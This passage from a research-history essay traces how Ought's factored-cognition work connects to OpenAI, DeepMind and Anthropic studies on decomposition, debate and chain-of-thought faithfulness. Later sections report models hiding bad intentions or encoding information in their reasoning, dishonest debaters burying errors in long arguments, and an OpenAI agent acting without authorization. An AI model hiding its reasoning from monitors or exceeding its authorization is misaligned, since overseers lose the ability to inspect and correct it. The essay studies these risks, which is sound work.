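The researchers tested the models on 40 popular books from 2020. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, a score human summaries sometimes received, but the model's average was well below the human average. Its summaries often read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level because errors accumulated from one level to the next. Training on every level of the tree was no better than training on the first small part of it.

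Missing context was a problem here too. When a character in *Pride and Prejudice* is asked for her hand, the model took this as a proposal of marriage, but the rest of the chapter shows that the man wants a dance. Wu and colleagues noted that a detail in a mystery novel may matter only in light of something revealed much later, and that resentment may build slowly through hints too small for any chapter summary. They suggested that a model could learn where to split the text, but doubted that this would solve everything.

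"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" says that 2018 papers by Christiano and Leike "directly inspired" its approach. It cites Ought once, for its film-review experiment, when it says that how far natural tasks can be decomposed remains an open question. The only contribution from Ought that it documents is therefore a doubt about the method. Ought and the book project both drew on Christiano, whose scheme Ought had set out to test and who managed the OpenAI team with Leike.

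The project also met much of the definition of a process-based system that Stuhlmüller and Byun published at Ought seven months later. Each summary is a meaningful task on its own, people give feedback on it separately, and no reward passes from one part of the tree to another. The project departs from the definition mainly by using a single network for every task.

Other researchers tested AI assistance without requiring decomposition. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic gave people difficult multiple-choice questions and an unreliable chatbot to consult. People with the chatbot did better than either the chatbot alone or people without it. They could talk to it however they liked, so the result supports AI assistance in general but provides little evidence about whether splitting tasks helps.

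### Iterated decomposition

By 2023 language models could do the work that Ought had given to volunteers. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) used them to answer questions about scientific papers for Elicit. In their method, a developer starts with a simple program that makes a few calls to a model, runs it on papers where she already has the right answers, and traces each wrong result to the step that failed. She improves that step by splitting it further, giving it more text or rewording its instructions, and tests the program again. Ought built a viewer called ICE that shows every call, so she can see whether the program picked the wrong paragraph or misread the right one.

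Elicit's existing method chose the paragraph that looked most relevant and answered from that alone. The refined programs did much better on new test papers:

| Question | Answers tested | Existing method | Refined program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
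| QASPER (questions about language-processing papers) | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The sample for placebo descriptions is very small, and the improvement was from 5 right answers to 13. On whether there was a placebo at all, the refined program was right for 47 of 48 papers, but a simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" was right for 45. The keyword search described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time, and Reppert and colleagues argue that it would also fail on vaguer questions such as adherence to treatment, which papers discuss in many different words.

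The researchers had built their own reasoning into the placebo program, with steps to list the groups in the trial, describe each one, and check whether any looked like a placebo group. The execution records show that these steps contributed almost nothing, which is a more awkward result for factored cognition. Nearly all the improvement came from asking the same question about every paragraph and combining the answers.

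Better paragraph selection and worked examples improved the program's results on adherence and QASPER. Adding a step to remove unnecessary paragraphs lowered accuracy on adherence from 61% to 54%. Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that their decompositions help mostly by letting the model make better use of long texts. That is useful, but it is weak evidence that hard reasoning can be split into small parts, and much of the advantage has probably gone now that models handle long documents well.

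The workflow also needs known answers, because the developer finds bad steps by working back from wrong results. She could not use it in this form on thirty-year forecasts.

### Shared people

Five of the book-summarization paper's seven authors had dealt with Ought, including Christiano and Leike. Of the other three, Nisan Stiennon donated to Ought because he thought factored cognition was a promising way to attack the alignment problem, Jeff Wu helped it fine-tune GPT-2, and Long Ouyang gave regular feedback on its experiments. Erol Can Akbaba, one of the people OpenAI paid to label summaries, had devised a strategy for Ought's 2019 experiments.

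A single citation therefore probably understates how well the OpenAI team knew Ought's work. The team may not have needed that work, though, because Christiano and Leike had already published the schemes it was putting into practice. Ought also drew on other researchers' ideas. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of OpenAI's amplification paper, came up with the relay game, and Christiano helped devise one of the strategies that Ought's judges tried.

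William Saunders is the clearest case of someone who took experience from Ought to an AI lab. He first visited Ought as a student in 2018, joined in May 2019 and became first author of the film-review study. By 2022 he was first author of *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, which he wrote with Wu, Ouyang, Leike and others at OpenAI. Like Ought's later experiments, that project was meant to help people judge answers they would struggle to judge alone. His time at Ought may well have shaped it. But recursive reward modeling also requires this kind of help, and Leike was a co-author, so it is unclear from Saunders's career which influence mattered more.

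The acknowledgements in *Iterated Decomposition* are weaker evidence of Ought's influence. Reppert and colleagues thank Leike, Uesato, Ethan Perez and Harrison Chase, among others, for advice on what to include, and Christiano for his thoughts on task decomposition. All of them had already done related work. Perez had published a method for decomposing questions in 2020, and Chase had released LangChain, a toolkit for chaining model calls, in 2022. The acknowledgements show who advised Ought, but not whether any of them changed their own work as a result.

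### Errors that hide in a decomposed argument

Decomposition is only useful for oversight if a bad argument contains a step that someone can recognize as bad. Ought found cases where this failed. In one, the false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. Judges missed this, and the person writing rebuttals couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations.

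Ordinary mistakes also add up, since one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. When EleutherAI, an open-source research group, tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic, working in steps raised accuracy from 15% to 66% on the shallowest problems. With three levels of nesting, working in steps was still more accurate than answering directly, but its accuracy was only 17%.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described "obfuscated arguments", a problem they had encountered in experiments where two people argue opposite sides before a judge. The dishonest debater gives a long argument that is wrong somewhere, and the honest debater can't find the error. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and each looks 99% certain. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, yet a judge who examines any one step will accept it. Ought's rule of rejecting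 an argument for its weakest step doesn't protect against this, because no step looks weak. Deeper trees, which Ought hoped would improve accuracy, give a dishonest debater more places to hide an error.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and a second, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The estimator can express doubt across many subclaims without having to find the flaw, and the prover has to show that particular estimates are too high or too low. The paper proves that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. The proof does not establish how many real arguments are stable.

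In this line of research, decomposition has become one part of a debate between AI systems, and a trained model chooses how to split the problem. DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also relies on AI assistance for human judges, with debate as a leading example. Such plans need people to be able to judge the piece a debate ends on, but they don't require every hard task to split into pieces that a person could do in 15 minutes without context.

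## Research on chain-of-thought faithfulness

Feedback on a model's steps is only useful if those steps led to its answer. In 2022, DeepMind researchers who compared process and outcome feedback warned that this may not be the case, because most of a language model's reasoning happens inside the network and need not match the text it produces. They made an exception for strictly modular systems, which split the reasoning between separate calls to a model, and cited a method by their co-author Antonia Creswell.

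Ought's researchers reached a similar view in early 2023. In an appendix to *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert and colleagues wrote that nobody can verify that a chain of thought was causally necessary for the answer that follows it. They proposed passing the reasoning to a second model call that has no other information from which it could solve the task. For example, one call could read a report of a drug trial and write that the control group received saline injections. If a second call then named the placebo from that sentence alone, the sentence must have contributed to the answer.

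### Thinking out loud as a safety method

In her August 2022 essay *Externalized reasoning oversight*, Tamera Lanham proposed making language models think out loud and checking the text for reasoning that people would reject, such as a plan to deceive them. An automated monitor could then stop an action before the model took it. This form of oversight depends on the written reasoning being faithful, so developers would first need tests of faithfulness and models that pass them.

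Lanham doesn't mention Ought in her acknowledgements, but she thanks William Saunders, who had worked there, and Owain Evans, who co-wrote the report on Ought's relay experiment. Stuhlmüller commented under her essay that her plan was similar to Ought's bet on supervising process. He wrote that the main difference was that Ought avoided end-to-end training of the reasoning, while Lanham left that option open. Ought hoped to get authentic reasoning from factored cognition. If steps don't share the wider context, the written output of each step has to include whatever later steps need.

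Anthropic tested a version of this idea the following year. Lanham also knew of it from DeepMind's selection-inference, a method by Creswell that Uesato's team had cited, and she pointed to that method in a reply collected in *All of tamera's Comments + Replies*. One model call picks out relevant statements from a text, and another draws a conclusion from them in a separate context. Lanham thought this might make long chains of motivated reasoning less likely.

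### Four tests of written reasoning

Lanham took the project to Anthropic. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and checked whether its answers changed. They couldn't observe the model's real reasoning, so they designed each test to rule out one way the written version might be misleading.

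One question says that 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model worked out that 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2% of Huhulians have at least four. The researchers tested reasoning like this in four ways:

- They cut it off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer is already settled, the remaining sentences probably played no part in it.
- They had another model add a mistake, and the original model continued from there. When 24% became 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%. It was evidently using the written figures.
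- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. If accuracy still rose, the model might be using the extra computation for reasoning that it doesn't write down.
- They had a model reword the reasoning without seeing the question. If accuracy fell, the original wording might have carried a hidden code.

The dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording barely changed it. Hidden computation and coded wording therefore don't explain why chain of thought helped this model.

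Results on the other two tests varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time and raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. On easy grade-school science questions, it changed fewer than 10% of answers, and the model scored 96% either way. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service exam, ranked second for reliance on the reasoning, but the model's accuracy there rose by only one percentage point.

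On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks, and suggested using a less capable model where faithfulness is important.

Samuel Bowman, a co-author, was more cautious about the effect of model size. In a reply to Lanham, he wrote that the results show less positive evidence of faithfulness in larger models, which is different from showing that faithfulness declines. I think the easy science questions illustrate this. A model that can answer them without written reasoning will give the same answer regardless of the reasoning it writes, but that reasoning may still be a sound way to reach the answer.

 

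Even so, Bowman found the overall picture "pretty discouraging" for standard chain of thought as a means of oversight. He also had in mind work from earlier in 2023 by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who planted cues in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. Models often followed the cue and then wrote a justification that didn't mention it.

### Splitting the question

At the same time, Anthropic released a second paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023), which tested whether a model reasons more faithfully when it has to split a question up.

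One of the researchers' questions is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In what they call factored decomposition, the model first writes two subquestions, asking when each band formed. It answers each in a fresh call that contains only that subquestion, giving 1996 and 2004. In a final call, it receives the original question with both answers and says yes. On harder questions, the model can insert earlier answers into later subquestions. The researchers also tried an intermediate method, chain-of-thought decomposition, in which the model writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single context.

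They used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and 300 questions from each of four sets:

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by corrupted reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
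| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The intermediate method helps show what the separate contexts contribute. The question-and-answer format alone accounted for most of the extra sensitivity to corrupted reasoning, but a user's wrong suggestion did even more damage with this format than with ordinary chain of thought. Separate contexts cut that damage by about two-thirds, because a call containing only "When was the band Paramore formed?" doesn't reveal which answer the user prefers.

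The corruption test is harder to interpret. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should have changed the answer, so even factored decomposition, at 33.6%, fell well short of full reliance on the written steps. The test also treats a model that notices a planted mistake and corrects it as if it had ignored its reasoning. Isolated calls have less chance to notice mistakes, so part of their higher score may come from correcting fewer errors.

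When users described their own opinions before asking a question, 14.7% of answers from factored decomposition disagreed with them, compared with 4.7% for chain of thought. The researchers themselves discounted this favorable result. The model often reasoned openly about what the user believed, so its agreement with users wasn't hidden bias. Factored decomposition probably did better only because its subquestions left out the user's views.

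Factored decomposition was more faithful than chain of thought but less accurate. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no written reasoning, and factored decomposition kept only a third of chain of thought's improvement over that score. Some subquestions made no sense without the rest of the problem, a difficulty Ought's human participants had also faced. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model and didn't know whether training would reduce the loss of accuracy.

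The method also doesn't meet the standard in Ought's appendix. The final call still includes the original question, so the model could ignore the dates and answer from information about the bands learned in training. To meet the standard, the final call would have to include only the two dates and ask which is earlier.

### The link to Ought

Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite three Ought works in a passage on task decomposition and factored cognition: Stuhlmüller's 2018 statement of the factored cognition hypothesis, the programming primer and *Iterated Decomposition*. These citations are the clearest documented link between Ought and faithfulness research. The name "factored decomposition" also resembles Ought's "factored cognition", although they don't explain its origin.

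The same passage lists several related methods from other groups, including Successive Prompting, which it describes as a less flexible version of factored decomposition. The paper cites the DeepMind and OpenAI experiments, rather than *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, for the idea of training models on their reasoning. Ethan Perez, one of Ought's advisers on *Iterated Decomposition*, set the project's direction. He and his colleagues knew Ought's work, but they could have run the experiment without it because they had enough other sources, including his own earlier method.

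Lanham and colleagues do not cite any of Ought's work. They take their definition of faithfulness from a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg and build on Turpin's findings and Lanham's essay. Their acknowledgements include Christiano, Saunders and Evans. Lanham and Radhakrishnan each worked on both papers, so the citations probably differ more because of the papers' subjects than because of what the researchers had read.

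Anthropic's joint summary, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, doesn't name Ought either. It suggests that if faithful reasoning makes models much less capable, developers could reserve it for high-stakes work such as AI-run alignment research. Ought had made a similar fallback argument for process supervision the year before, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that Anthropic's researchers got the idea from Ought.

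### From faithfulness to monitorability

Researchers later applied cue tests like Turpin's to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on where a cue appears and how it reaches the model.

Other tests check whether a model's answer changes after it unlearns the knowledge behind a reasoning step, or compare the written steps with activity inside the network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that even tests meant to supply a "ground truth" remain tied to particular tasks. It also describes attempts to improve faithfulness by giving the written reasoning a stronger causal role in producing the answer. Ought wanted something close to this, but other researchers had been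 pursuing it too. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) still cites Radhakrishnan and colleagues, so Ought's idea is connected, at least indirectly, to current work through Anthropic.

Much of the safety debate has moved to the more practical question of monitorability, or whether someone reading a chain of thought can catch misbehavior. Reasoning can leave things out and still reveal a harmful plan. In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak gave two reasons to expect this. Computations that are complicated enough don't fit inside the network's hidden processing, so a model has to write some of them down. Models also tend to write out their plans, and often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to.

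The first reason fits Lanham's finding that a model relied most on written reasoning when it did poorly without it. It also implies that monitoring will get harder as models learn to do more without written reasoning, and developers have begun to report this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in monitorability and can do many more tasks with no chain of thought. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos-class models. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remained legible and informative.

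Chain-of-thought monitoring can still be valuable. After an OpenAI agent acted without authorization against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said its monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

### When feedback teaches a model to hide

Process supervision can make reasoning less faithful. If training rewards steps that look good to a rater, a model can learn to write such steps without changing how it reaches its answer. Lanham warned in her 2022 essay that training a model on approval of its reasoning might push it to obscure that reasoning or encode messages in it. Davies and Bearman explain that penalizing particular content in a chain of thought gives a model an incentive to hide bad intentions without changing its behavior. The *MONA* loan experiment offers a small example, in which the ordinarily trained model conveyed nationality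 through tone.

This complicates Ought's 2022 argument, which treated feedback on steps and reasoning that people can inspect as going together. When a single network writes everything, more feedback on its steps may make its reasoning harder to inspect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges this trade-off in an issue brief, which says that process supervision may improve safety but may require training the chain of thought. The brief adds that future research could show this to be the right choice even if it makes monitoring less effective. OpenAI avoided the problem in *Let's Verify Step by Step* by using its PRM only to choose among finished solutions.

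A model's reasoning may become hard to read even if training doesn't target it directly. One reader of Lanham's essay pointed out that training on correct conclusions rewards a model for packing more meaning into each word than people do, so its writing may drift away from ordinary language.

Ought's separated subtasks would remove part of a model's incentive to hide its reasoning. As with MONA, no step could earn reward for passing hidden information to a later one. Separate contexts can also keep a component from seeing information that would bias it.

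But if people reward a component's subanswers for being convincing, it can still learn to write convincing false ones. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* conceded that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training adjusts every layer to make the whole network work. Ought's staff didn't expect to avoid end-to-end training entirely, and argued only that reducing it would help. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prompted an already trained model, so their experiment doesn't show whether separated subtasks stay faithful once training rewards them.

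Faithfulness is harder to ensure in more capable models because they can do more reasoning without writing it down, and separate contexts limit only the information available to each call. Developers could compensate by making the subtasks smaller, but this might further reduce accuracy, which factored decomposition already lowered in Anthropic's test.
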